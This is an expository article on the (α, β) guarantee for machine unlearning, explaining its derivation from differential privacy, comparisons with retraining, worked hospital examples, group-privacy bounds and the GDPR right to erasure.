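# The (α, β) Guarantee for Machine Unlearning and Its Limits

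## What deleting data from a trained model requires, and the probability tools used

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Cao and Yang named the problem in 2015, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Researchers have since proposed many unlearning methods, and they have also had to define what counts as success. A widely used definition is the (α, β) guarantee, which roughly requires that no outcome be much more likely after a deletion than after retraining without the deleted records. The form of the bound comes from differential privacy, an older theory about publishing statistics on a group of people without exposing any one of them.

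### Why deleting the row is not enough

Suppose a hospital has records on 100 patients, each a 1 if the patient has a certain rare disease and a 0 if not. Exactly one patient has it, and the hospital publishes the average, 0.01. That patient then asks for erasure, and the hospital deletes the row. Anyone who knows that the other 99 patients don't have the disease can still work out the deleted value from the published average.

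A trained model has the same problem as that average, but it consists of many more numbers, and they are much harder to correct. The hospital can correct the average by multiplying by 100, subtracting the deleted value and dividing by 99. A neural network has no single term to subtract, because its training is a long series of small adjustments to the parameters, and each adjustment depends on both some of the records and the results of earlier adjustments. Without the deleted record, the first adjustment that used it would have been different, and so would every later one. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, calls each record's contribution to such a model "diffuse" in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) and notes that methods for tracing it are still a research topic. The leftover influence can also do harm. Gupta, Jung and colleagues point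 out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) that attackers can extract individual training records from models trained in standard ways.

The legal motive comes mainly from Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims, in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The right applies to a trained model only if the model still contains personal data. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so authorities have to judge case by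 case whether a model is anonymous. If training was unlawful, they may order the erasure of part of the dataset or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model itself. The CNIL also holds that people can exercise their rights against a model that is not anonymous, but it allows the cost of retraining to be considered when deciding whether a request is proportionate. The GDPR may be amended. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and streamline the rules on AI training.

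### Retraining as the baseline

Rerunning the training algorithm from scratch on the remaining records clearly works, because the deleted records (the forget set) then play no part in the computation. Retraining is therefore the standard for every other method in most of the literature.

Retraining after every withdrawal is impractical for many organisations, because training a large model can take weeks and withdrawals keep arriving. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email that one of its authors had received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records on half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data. Researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

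Any algorithm can delete a record by retraining without it, so Ginart and colleagues treat deletion as a problem of computing time and work out how much time can be saved. Training has to read each of the n records at least once. Even if deletions took no time, the first training run, averaged over m requests, would require about n/m record-readings per request. With a million records and a thousand requests, that minimum is on the order of a thousand record-readings per request, whereas full retraining needs about a million each time.

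Methods for closing this gap fall into two groups. Exact unlearning produces the same result as retraining, but faster, while approximate unlearning produces a result close to it.

Ginart and colleagues built two algorithms that delete data exactly, and usually with little computation, from k-means clustering, which sorts data points into k groups around k centres. The first rounds the centres to a grid at every step and saves its intermediate results. Removing one point from a large group barely moves the group's centre, so the rounded centre usually stays where it was. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm goes back through the saved steps to check whether any rounded centre would have changed. If none would have, it keeps the existing centres, which are the ones retraining would give. If one would have, or if the deleted point was among the randomly chosen starting centres, it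 retrains. The second algorithm splits the data into parts and recomputes only what depends on the part that held the deleted point (SISA, a later method, applies a similar idea to models of any kind). Across six datasets, the two algorithms made deletion more than a hundred times faster on average than a standard k-means procedure, with clusters of comparable quality.

Both tricks require planning for deletion before training starts. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) observes that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for a large model already trained in the ordinary way, so most work is approximate. An approximate method edits the original model, for example with further training steps or a correction to the parameters. Researchers then have to show that the result is close enough to what retraining would produce, which requires a measure of closeness.

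Retraining remains the point of comparison in both cases, and Yoon and colleagues think researchers who work on language models have lost sight of this. Many papers in that area use "unlearning" to mean training a model to refuse certain questions or making particular answers less likely. These methods often score well on tests that measure how rarely the model reproduces a given answer. But a model retrained without the forget set might still get some of those answers partly right, from general knowledge or from context. In that case, a model that always refuses would score better than the retrained model but behave less like it. Refusal may be what a safety team wants, but it is a different goal from removing the influence of particular records.

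### Why the comparison is between distributions

Retraining on the same data usually gives a different model each time, because training involves chance. It typically starts from random parameter values and takes the records in random order, and k-means in its usual form picks its starting centres at random. Ginart and colleagues remark that the desired result of a deletion is "fairly obvious" when training involves no chance, because there is only one correct model to match. Nobody had yet defined deletion for randomised training, and doing so was their main conceptual contribution.

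Their definition compares distributions, meaning the full list of possible models with the probability of each. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the dataset, D₋ᵢ for the dataset without record i, and R for the deletion procedure, which receives the dataset, the trained model and the index of the record to delete. Deletion is exact if

$$R(D, A(D), i) \;=_d\; A(D_{-i}),$$

where $=_d$ means "has the same distribution as". The probabilities run over all the random choices in training and in deletion.

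A deletion procedure can return a model that retraining could have produced and still reveal the deleted data, so requiring only a possible result of retraining is too weak. Suppose that training on the remaining records gives model P in 70% of runs and model Q in 30%, and that a deletion procedure returns P if the deleted patient had the disease and Q if not. Its output is always a possible result of retraining, yet it reveals the deleted value to anyone who knows the rule. Matching distributions rules this out, since the procedure must then return P in 70% of runs and Q in 30% whatever the deleted record contained.

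Successful unlearning is therefore a property of the procedure, and can't be determined from any single model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) notes that measuring it means estimating how close two distributions are. Doing that by brute force requires retraining many times, which unlearning was meant to avoid. This is a large part of why methods that come with a proof are appealing.

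The theory compares distributions by the probabilities they assign to events. An event is a set of models, usually those that share some property. For example, the event "the model flags patient 12 as high-risk" consists of every parameter setting that would flag patient 12. The theory uses sets because each individual model typically has probability zero when parameters vary continuously, so comparing the probabilities of individual models is uninformative. Two distributions are the same if they assign every event the same probability. Approximate unlearning only requires these probabilities to be close, and differential privacy provides a way to specify how close.

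### Differential privacy

Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 for the release of statistics. It concerns a randomised algorithm M that takes a dataset and publishes something, whether an average or a whole trained model. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours X and X′ and every event O,

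$$\Pr[M(X) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in O] + \delta.$$

The condition applies to each pair of datasets in both orders, so neither dataset can make any event much more likely than the other does. When δ = 0, the ratio between the two probabilities can be at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 for ε = 1.

Every value lies between 0 and 1, so removing one of the hospital's 100 records changes the average by at most 0.01. Removing the one sick patient changes it by exactly that much, from 0.01 to 0. Before publishing the average, the hospital adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density at a distance z from its centre is proportional to e^(−z/b). Suppose the scale b, which is also the average size of the noise, is 0.02. The published number is centred on 0.01 if the patient's record is in the data and on 0 if it is not. For any published value,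 the distances to those two centres differ by at most 0.01, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(0.01/0.02) = e^0.5, or about 1.65. The probability of an event is the density summed over the event, so the two probabilities of any event also differ by at most this factor. For datasets of this size, the release is (0.5, 0)-differentially private.

| Event: the published number is | Probability with the record | Probability without it | Larger divided by smaller |
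|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 30.3% | 50.0% | 1.65 |
| between 0 and 0.01 | 19.7% | 19.7% | 1.00 |
| above 0.01 | 50.0% | 30.3% | 1.65 |
| above 0.05 | 6.8% | 4.1% | 1.65 |

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the sick patient's record was in the data, and then sees a published value above 0.01, they should raise their estimate to about 62%. No published value can justify a higher estimate, whereas the exact average would have shown them whether the record was there.

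Noise of this size is twice as large as the true average, which makes the published figure nearly useless for a disease this rare. This kind of privacy requires less noise for larger groups. With 10,000 patients, one record could move the average by only 0.0001, so noise fifty to a hundred times smaller would be enough, and a scale of 0.0002 would give exactly the same guarantee.

The slack δ covers events that are possible with one dataset but impossible with the other, which no ratio can bound. Suppose the hospital instead picks its noise uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The published number then lies between −0.09 and 0.11 with the patient's record, and between −0.10 and 0.10 without it. A number above 0.10 has a probability of 5% in the first case and zero in the second, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, however large ε is. A δ of 0.05 covers the gap, so the release is (0,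 0.05)-differentially private. This guarantee is poor because a number above 0.10 proves that the record was there. Even an algorithm that picked one of the 100 records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. A δ is therefore reassuring only when it is far below one divided by the number of records.

The post-processing rule is a property of differential privacy that matters a great deal for trained models. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is any further computation on its output that does not use the data again. Whether the further result lands in a given set depends only on whether M's output was one of the values that lead there, and the definition already bounds the probability of that event. Rounding, recombining or analyzing a private output therefore cannot reveal more about the data than the output itself did.

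A model's predictions are computed from its parameters. If the training algorithm is differentially private, the bound on the parameters therefore also applies to all the model's predictions.

Privacy and deletion are separate requirements, as Ginart and colleagues show with an extreme case. Suppose an algorithm outputs its entire dataset. After a deletion request, it outputs the dataset without the deleted row, exactly as a fresh run on the remaining data would. The deletion is perfect, but the algorithm provides no privacy. Differential privacy compares one algorithm's outputs on two datasets, whereas unlearning compares two procedures, deletion and retraining, that are supposed to produce the same result. The (α, β) guarantee applies differential privacy's inequality, with its ratio and its slack, to the second comparison.

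## The definition: staying close to retraining within a ratio and a slack

Write S for the forget set and D∖S for the records that remain. A deletion procedure R satisfies the (α, β) guarantee for a training algorithm A if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every event E,

$$\Pr[R(D, A(D), S) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S) \in E] + \beta.$$

The left side is the probability that the model is in E after deletion. The right side is the probability that a retrained model is in E, multiplied by the ratio e^α, plus the slack β. Together, e^α and β limit how much more likely an event can be after deletion than after retraining. If α and β are both zero, no event can be more likely after deletion. No event can be less likely either, because its complement would then be more likely. The two distributions are therefore the same, which is exact deletion.

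### The inequality, clause by clause

Suppose the hospital deletes patient 12's record from a model that predicts disease. A model retrained without the record would still flag patient 12 as high-risk in 20% of runs, because other patients with similar histories fell ill. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the model left by the deletion procedure may flag the patient in at most 22.2% of runs (0.2 × e^0.1 + 0.001, where e^0.1 ≈ 1.105).

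The inequality also covers the opposite event. Retraining leaves the patient unflagged in 80% of runs, so deletion may leave the patient unflagged in at most 88.5% and must flag the patient in at least 11.5%. A procedure that taught the model never to flag patient 12 would break the guarantee. As *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* notes, unlearning has to remove only the knowledge that came from training on the record.

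"Every event" includes events that nobody would think of checking, so the definition is much stricter than a requirement that the parameters be similar. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a linear model in which each record affects only its own weight. The weight is non-zero if the model was trained with the record and exactly zero otherwise. A correction that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings the parameters very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the record was there. Let E be the event that this weight is not zero. Its probability is 0 after retraining and 1 after the correction, so β would have to be 1 however large α is.

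The bound applies to the models themselves, even when the public sees only predictions, which Gupta and colleagues note is the stricter choice. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) proves that the post-processing rule from differential privacy also holds for unlearning procedures that store only the model.

The bound must hold for every record in every dataset, however unusual. Its probabilities are not taken over patients, so a good average cannot hide a few people who are poorly protected. A method that relies on noise must add enough to cover the most unusual case.

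Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, consider this wasteful and define a version for a single fixed dataset and forget set. In their experiments on image data, the noise needed for the same certificate varied about tenfold between records. But the amount of noise now depends on the deleted record and so reveals something about it. The certificate also does not directly cover a series of requests.

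### What an observer can conclude

The argument for the definition starts from someone who suspects that a company skipped retraining. Gupta and colleagues want no event to "substantially increase an observer's confidence" that the company failed to retrain. If retraining is what a deletion request calls for, and nobody who examines the model can tell that it did not happen, then the person who made the request has lost very little. (Whether retraining is the right standard is a separate dispute. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that a procedure can match it and still expose deleted records.)

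Ginart and colleagues compare retraining to the one-time pad in encryption. Perfect secrecy requires a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. This is rarely practical, so working systems use weaker kinds of secrecy. Retraining is also simple and correct but impractical. They mention that the requirement to match it exactly could be relaxed by accepting a statistical approximation or by assuming that the observer has limited computing power. The (α, β) guarantee is a statistical approximation, so it holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power.

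When β = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that the company skipped retraining by at most e^α. Someone who starts by thinking there is a 50% chance of this can end at no more than 52.5% if α = 0.1, or 73% if α = 1.

The guarantee also limits every possible test. An observer who wants to catch skipped retraining has to choose some set of models E and raise the alarm when the company's model falls in it. Let f be the false-alarm rate, meaning the probability that a genuinely retrained model falls in E. The probability that the test detects unlearning is then at most

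$$e^{\alpha} f + \beta.$$

With f = 1%, α = 1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives about 2.8%, so a test that wrongly accuses 1 in 100 honest companies would catch fewer than 3 in 100 of those that used the deletion procedure. With α = 10, it gives about 22,000%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The table keeps β at 0.001 in the two detection columns and at zero in the last.

| α | Highest detection rate when f = 1% | Highest detection rate when f = 0.01% | Highest belief that retraining was skipped, starting from 50% |
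|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.13% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 0.30% | 95.3% |
| 5 | no limit | 1.6% | 99.3% |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | 99.995% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guarantee no longer rules out any test once α exceeds about 4.6. At α = 10, it restricts only tests with a false-alarm rate below about one in 22,000. The tests it doesn't rule out may not exist, so a procedure with a proven α of 10 may still be very hard to tell from retraining, but the proof is not evidence of that.

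An observer can also fail to catch a company that skipped retraining. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) uses both kinds of error to derive a limit on any observer's advantage. If the two error rates are equal, each must be at least (1 − β)/(1 + e^α). For β = 0.001, that is 47% at α = 0.1 and 27% at α = 1, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a public competition, uses the same relationship to estimate the ratio from the error rates that actual tests achieve.

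A procedure can satisfy the guarantee with many different pairs (α, β). Suppose a model has a single parameter, and its values after unlearning and after retraining follow bell curves of the same width whose centres are half a standard deviation apart. These two distributions satisfy the guarantee with (0, 0.197), (1, 0.0068) and (2, 0.00001). For a given α, the smallest β that works is the largest value, over all events, of the unlearning probability minus e^α times the retraining probability. Statisticians call this quantity the hockey-stick divergence, and *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a way to test from samples whether it is zero.

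Two companies can therefore publish different pairs for equally good procedures. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) avoids this problem by certifying a whole curve, which gives the lowest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate.

### What the slack permits

Even a small β allows a company to ignore some deletion requests. Suppose that for each request, the company does nothing with probability β and otherwise retrains without the deleted data. The probability of any event E is then (1 − β) times its probability under retraining, plus β times its probability under the old model. This is at most the retraining probability plus β, so the company satisfies the guarantee with α = 0.

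With β = 0.01 and a thousand requests, the company would ignore ten of them on average. With β = 0.001, the chance that it ignores at least one is still 63%. Ignoring even one becomes unlikely only when β is far below one divided by the number of requests. At β = 0.000001, for instance, the chance is 0.1%. The definition also doesn't limit what happens in the bad case, so the company could publish the deleted record in full instead of leaving the model alone.

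When α = 0, every procedure that satisfies the guarantee resembles this company. The smallest β that works is then the total variation distance between the procedure's output distribution and retraining's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard theorem that one can draw jointly from two distributions so that the results differ with probability equal to this distance. A (0, β) procedure thus behaves as if, with probability at least 1 − β, it returned exactly what retraining would have returned, and otherwise returned something else.

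Ullah and colleagues use the theorem to remove the slack. They design training algorithms for which the distributions of the original and retrained models are at most a distance ρ apart. Their deletion procedure keeps the existing computation when it could also have come from the remaining data. Otherwise it recomputes, which happens for roughly a fraction ρ of requests. The result matches retraining exactly, so a larger ρ increases computing time without weakening the guarantee.

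β limits the total amount of probability in excess of the ratio bound. Guo and colleagues describe their δ, which plays the same role, as "conceptually" an upper bound on the probability that the ratio bound fails, which is a useful picture but not quite what the inequality requires. Suppose retraining gives models P and Q half the time each, and deletion gives P 51% of the time and Q 49%. This satisfies the guarantee with α = 0 and β = 0.01. Yet P is more likely after deletion than after retraining, so the ratio exceeds e⁰ = 1 for an outcome that occurs 51% of the time, even though the excess probability is only one percentage point.

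### One direction or both

The inequality stops deletion from making an event much more likely than retraining would, but it restricts decreases in likelihood less strictly. Gupta and colleagues chose this deliberately, following Ginart and colleagues. The latter note that their definition allows retraining to produce some models that deletion never would. An observer who sees such a model can conclude that the company retrained. Neither group objects, because this only makes the observer more confident that the company complied.

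Suppose again that retraining gives P and Q half the time each, and that the deletion procedure always returns P. P now has probability 1 instead of ½, so the procedure passes with α = ln 2, or about 0.69, and β = 0. The reverse requirement is that retraining must not make any event much more likely than deletion does:

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[R(D, A(D), S) \in E] + \beta.$$

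For the event "the model is Q", the left side is ½ and the probability on the right is zero. Multiplying zero by the ratio still gives zero, so the procedure fails for every β below ½.

The leniency of the one-sided version can expose the deleted data. The rule that returns P if the deleted patient had the disease and Q if not reveals the diagnosis, yet it also satisfies the one-sided version with α = ln 2 and β = 0. The reasoning about an observer who suspects that retraining was skipped does not apply to one who wants to learn the contents of the deleted record.

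The two-sided version prevents this. The remaining data are the same whether or not the deleted patient was ill, so the retraining reference is the same too. If β = 0, the two-sided guarantee keeps the output distributions for an ill and a healthy patient each within a factor e^α of that reference, and therefore within a factor e^(2α) of each other. With α = ln 2, no output could be more than four times as likely in one case as in the other.

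The one-sided and two-sided versions are closer when α is small. Applying the one-sided inequality to the opposite of an event gives a reverse bound with a ratio of 1 and a slack of 1 − e^(−α)(1 − β). At α = ln 2 and β = 0, this slack is ½, the slack required in the P and Q example. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, it is about 0.096, which gives some protection but is nearly a hundred times the two-sided version's slack of 0.001. For patient 12, the one-sided version allowed the flagging rate to fall from 20% to 11.5%, while the two-sided version with the same parameters would not let it fall below 18%.

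The choice may have mattered little in practice so far. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) says that, as far as its authors know, every actual unlearning algorithm satisfies the symmetric version. Recent work such as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) defines closeness in both directions. Still, proving only the one-sided inequality does not rule out the procedure that leaks the diagnosis.

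### Five published versions

The letters α and β come from Gupta and colleagues. Their full definition has a third parameter, γ, because they allow people to choose requests after seeing what the company has published. With probability γ, the sequence of requests may be one for which the bound fails. Most other papers write ε and δ for the ratio and the slack, as in differential privacy.

Two other versions of the definition have influenced the field. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) study long sequences of changes to a dataset in *Descent-to-Delete*, and Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) study the deletion of many records at once in *Remember What You Want to Forget*.

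| Version | Reference | Directions | Requests | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues (2019) | Plain retraining | One | One record | δ for the ratio, with α = ln(1/δ); no slack |
| Guo and colleagues (2019) | Plain retraining | Two | One record, later extended to several | ε and δ |
| Neel and colleagues (2020) | Plain retraining, compared after publication | Two | A sequence of additions and deletions | ε and δ |
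| Sekhari and colleagues (2021) | Retraining followed by an empty deletion | Two | Up to m records at once | ε and δ |
| Gupta and colleagues (2021) | Plain retraining | One | A sequence of additions and deletions, possibly chosen in response to what is published | α, β and γ |

The symbols are easy to misread when comparing papers because their meanings vary. Ginart and colleagues define only exact deletion in their main text, but an appendix offers "one possible relaxation", in which the probability of any event after retraining must be at least δ times its probability after deletion. A good procedure has a δ close to 1 in their notation, but close to 0 in everyone else's. Neel and colleagues use α and β to describe accuracy, where α is an amount of excess error and β is the probability of exceeding it.

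Later papers also tend to credit Ginart and colleagues with more than the appendix contains. For instance, Benarroch and colleagues attribute to them a formula with an additive δ, which the appendix does not have. They also restate Sekhari and colleagues' definition with one inequality instead of two.

### Retraining, or retraining and then deleting nothing

When the reference is plain retraining, the ratio helps only if training is random. Suppose that training on the remaining records always gives the same model M. Retraining then has zero probability of giving any other model, so the deletion procedure may return a different model with probability at most β, however large α is. An approximate method almost never returns exactly M. To make use of the ratio, the company has to add randomness to training, usually as noise. Sekhari and colleagues object that this makes the model worse even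 if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

Sekhari and colleagues' definition compares two runs. In one, the company trains on all the data and then deletes S. In the other, it trains on the data without S and then runs the deletion procedure with an empty request. The procedure can add noise in both runs, so training need not be random, and a company that has received no requests can use the noiseless model. They add that their version includes the older comparison as a special case, because an empty deletion can add the noise that training would otherwise have needed.

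The drawback is that the reference now depends on the deletion procedure. A procedure that always discards the model and returns one with every parameter set to zero satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0, because both runs end in the same useless model. It would fail a comparison with plain retraining, unless retraining also produced zeros. The definition of Sekhari and colleagues therefore needs a separate limit on error, which they supply by asking how many records a procedure can delete before its expected error on new data becomes too large.

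*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) loosens the reference further and accepts any "certifying algorithm" that has no access to the forget set. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) shows that if a deletion procedure met this kind of definition for every training algorithm, its output would be nearly the same whether it started from the trained model or from a dummy model with every parameter set to zero. Any useful proof therefore has to refer to how the model was trained. The paper also warns against treating a certificate as a privacy guarantee without checking that the model still works.

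Researchers have not settled on one reference. Four of the papers discussed in the survey by Benarroch and colleagues compare with full retraining, including two from 2025. Three others from 2025 use the version of Sekhari and colleagues, as do Benarroch and colleagues.

The basic definition from Neel and colleagues requires only that the published model resemble a published retrained model, so the company may keep a secret state, such as a more accurate copy without noise, that still carries traces of the deleted record. They call a procedure "perfect" if it works from the published model alone. The basic definition allows more efficient algorithms, but people who request deletion then have to trust the company to keep the secret state secure.

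### From one request to many

A guarantee for one deletion request gives little assurance about the hundredth, because each deletion after the first starts from a model that is only approximately right. Huang and Canonne work out how the errors add up for procedures that keep no information besides the model and leave it unchanged when the request is empty.

With two successive requests, the model after the first deletion is within (ε, δ) of a model trained without the first set of records. Running the second deletion on both keeps them within (ε, δ), since that is only further computation. The second deletion then has its own error relative to a model trained without either set. Combining the two steps gives a ratio of e^(2ε) and a slack of δ(1 + e^ε). After k requests, the parameters are

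$$\varepsilon' = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta' = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, ten requests give ε′ = 1 and a δ′ of about 0.000016, which is still a meaningful guarantee. A hundred requests give ε′ = 10 and a δ′ of about 0.21, which is close to worthless. These figures are upper limits, and a particular procedure may achieve lower values.

The versions in Neel et al. and Gupta et al. avoid this calculation by requiring the same parameters at every step of the sequence, so the algorithm must keep its errors from building up. This requirement still does not make β safe for a large number of requests, because the company that ignores each request with probability β also meets the bound at every step.

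Gupta and colleagues end their paper with a warning that guarantees of this kind "are not meaningful absent a specification of those parameters". They fear that companies will adopt the technique with large values that guarantee very little, and gloss over this in public. They recommend that anyone who uses it in a product publish the parameters and explain precisely what they guarantee. The concern is realistic, because Huang and Canonne observe that deployed systems commonly use values of ε much larger than 1. A company could truthfully announce "certified deletion" with α = 10, even though an observer with a 1% false-alarm rate might still detect the unlearned model every time. Since the published versions of the guarantee differ so much, the company would also have to state its reference, whether the bound holds in both directions, and how many requests it covers.

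## Training privately and leaving the model alone

The (α, β) guarantee takes its inequality from differential privacy, which suggests a very cheap way to meet it. A company trains its model with differential privacy from the start. When someone asks for deletion, the company erases the row from its database and leaves the model as it is. The deletion procedure simply returns its input:

$$R(D, A(D), S) = A(D).$$

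For a single record, the guarantee follows directly from differential privacy. The datasets with and without the record are neighbours, so the probability of every event under A(D) is at most e^ε times its probability under A(D∖S), plus δ, which is the guarantee with α = ε and β = δ. Differential privacy covers each pair of datasets in both orders, so the two-sided version holds as well. An empty deletion leaves the model unchanged, so the reference can be either plain retraining or retraining followed by an empty deletion.

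Private training usually means noisy gradient descent. At each step, the company limits how much any one record can change the parameters, then adds enough random noise to mask a change of that size.

Huang and Canonne credit Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan with noting in 2020 that training with differential privacy provides deletion with no further change to the model. Sekhari and colleagues stated a version for groups of records as a lemma in 2021. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea "folklore".

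The main advantage of training privately is that the company can discard the training data and any intermediate results afterward, leaving no secret state for anyone to steal. Retraining requires the company to keep the data for as long as deletion requests may arrive, and Huang and Canonne point out that this leaves the data open to breaches. Faster exact methods usually keep intermediate results too. With a private model, handling a deletion request also takes no computing time.

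Leaving the model unchanged has two further advantages. Nobody can learn about a deleted record by comparing the model before and after the request, because the two are identical. The guarantee also covers copies that other people have already downloaded, which a later correction to the company's own copy would not change.

### From one record to a group

A forget set may hold many records, and the protection weakens with each one. Number the records to be deleted from 1 to k, and write D_j for the dataset without the first j of them, so that D₀ is the full dataset and D_k is what remains at the end. Each D_j is a neighbour of the next. Applying the privacy inequality to the first pair gives

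$$\Pr[A(D_0)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_1)\in E] + \delta.$$

The same inequality bounds the probability on the right in terms of D₂. Substituting it gives

$$\Pr[A(D_0)\in E] \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D_2)\in E] + \delta(1+e^{\varepsilon}).$$

After k substitutions, the ratio is e^(kε) and the slack is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). This is a geometric series, so the guarantee holds with

$$\alpha = k\varepsilon, \qquad \beta = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

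This result is called group privacy. The slack grows faster than k because each new δ is multiplied by the ratio from the earlier steps. When ε = 0, that ratio is 1, so the slack is just kδ. Ullah and colleagues use this addition rule for the total variation distance.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the values match those for successive deletion requests. Ten records give α = 1 and a β of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so an observer who wrongly accuses 1% of honest companies would detect at most 2.7% of cases in which the company left the model alone. A hundred records give α = 10 and a β of about 0.21, which makes the guarantee useless. From 116 records on, the formula gives a β above 1, so it guarantees nothing. To cover a hundred records with α = 1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the company would have to train with ε = 0.01 and a δ of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and so add more than ten times as much noise.

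### A tighter rule for Gaussian noise

The ordinary rule for groups has to hold for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm, including one that publishes a record in full with probability δ. Training with Gaussian noise never does this, so a definition that describes such noise more closely gives a better bound.

The definition uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are by averaging a power of the ratio between them:

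$$D_\lambda(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\lambda}\right].$$

A larger order λ gives more weight to outcomes where the ratio is extreme. Bun and Steinke introduced ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) in 2016. An algorithm satisfies it if the divergence is at most ρλ for every order λ above 1 and every pair of neighbours. For datasets that differ in k records, the bound becomes k²ρλ.

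The square comes from the Gaussian shape of the noise. If one record can shift a quantity by at most s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence is at most λs²/(2σ²), so ρ = s²/(2σ²). Together, k records can shift the quantity by at most ks, which multiplies ρ by k².

A k² may look worse than the ordinary rule's k, but ρ is on a different scale from ε. Converting back to the usual parameters gives

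$$\alpha = k^2\rho + 2k\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\beta)}$$

for any β the company chooses. When ρ is small, the second term dominates and α grows roughly in proportion to k, as before. The improvement is in the slack, which no longer grows with k.

The table compares the two rules for noise with ρ = 0.00018, which gives ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one record. The last column gives the exact detection rate of the best possible test when the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to a single number.

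| Records deleted | Ordinary rule: α | Ordinary rule: β | zCDP rule: α, with β = 10⁻⁶ | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.000016 | 1.02 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0014 | 5.4 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.21 | 11.8 | 33% |

For a hundred records, neither pair of parameters rules out a test that detects every case at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the best test for this noise detects only a third of cases at that rate. A company that reports only α and β may therefore understate how well it protects large groups.

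### Deletion does not imply privacy

The converse is false because an algorithm can satisfy the guarantee without protecting privacy, as the one that outputs its entire dataset does. If the hospital recomputes its exact average after the sick patient asks for deletion, the figure falls from 0.01 to 0. The deletion satisfies the guarantee with α = β = 0, but anyone who saw both averages can work out that the deleted patient had the disease. Cohen and colleagues make the same point with exact sums.

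Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, trace the failure to the definition. Requiring published results to match retraining does not ensure privacy, because it does not limit what those results reveal. With unlimited computing time, a company can always match retraining by recomputing, with no loss of accuracy, but it cannot keep even a simple running count private without adding error.

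Sekhari and colleagues identify a special case in which the converse holds. If a deletion procedure ignores which records it is supposed to delete, its output depends on the training data only through the original model. The two-sided guarantee for up to m deletions then requires this output to be nearly the same with or without any m records, which is differential privacy for groups of m. Deleting without looking at the request therefore requires privacy, which reduces accuracy.

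### How many deletions a private model can absorb

Deletion capacity measures this cost. It is the largest number of records that a company can delete under the guarantee before the model's expected error rises too far above the best achievable. Write F(w) for the average loss of model w on new data and F* for the lowest possible value. The capacity at error level τ is

$$m(\tau) = \max\Big\{m : \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{S\subseteq D,\,|S|\le m} F\big(R(D,A(D),S)\big) - F^*\Big] \le \tau\Big\}.$$

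The expectation is over the random dataset and the randomness of the algorithms. The inner maximum means the model must still work if the people who leave are the ones whose absence hurts it most. Sekhari and colleagues introduced the measure with τ fixed at 0.01, and Huang and Canonne let τ vary.

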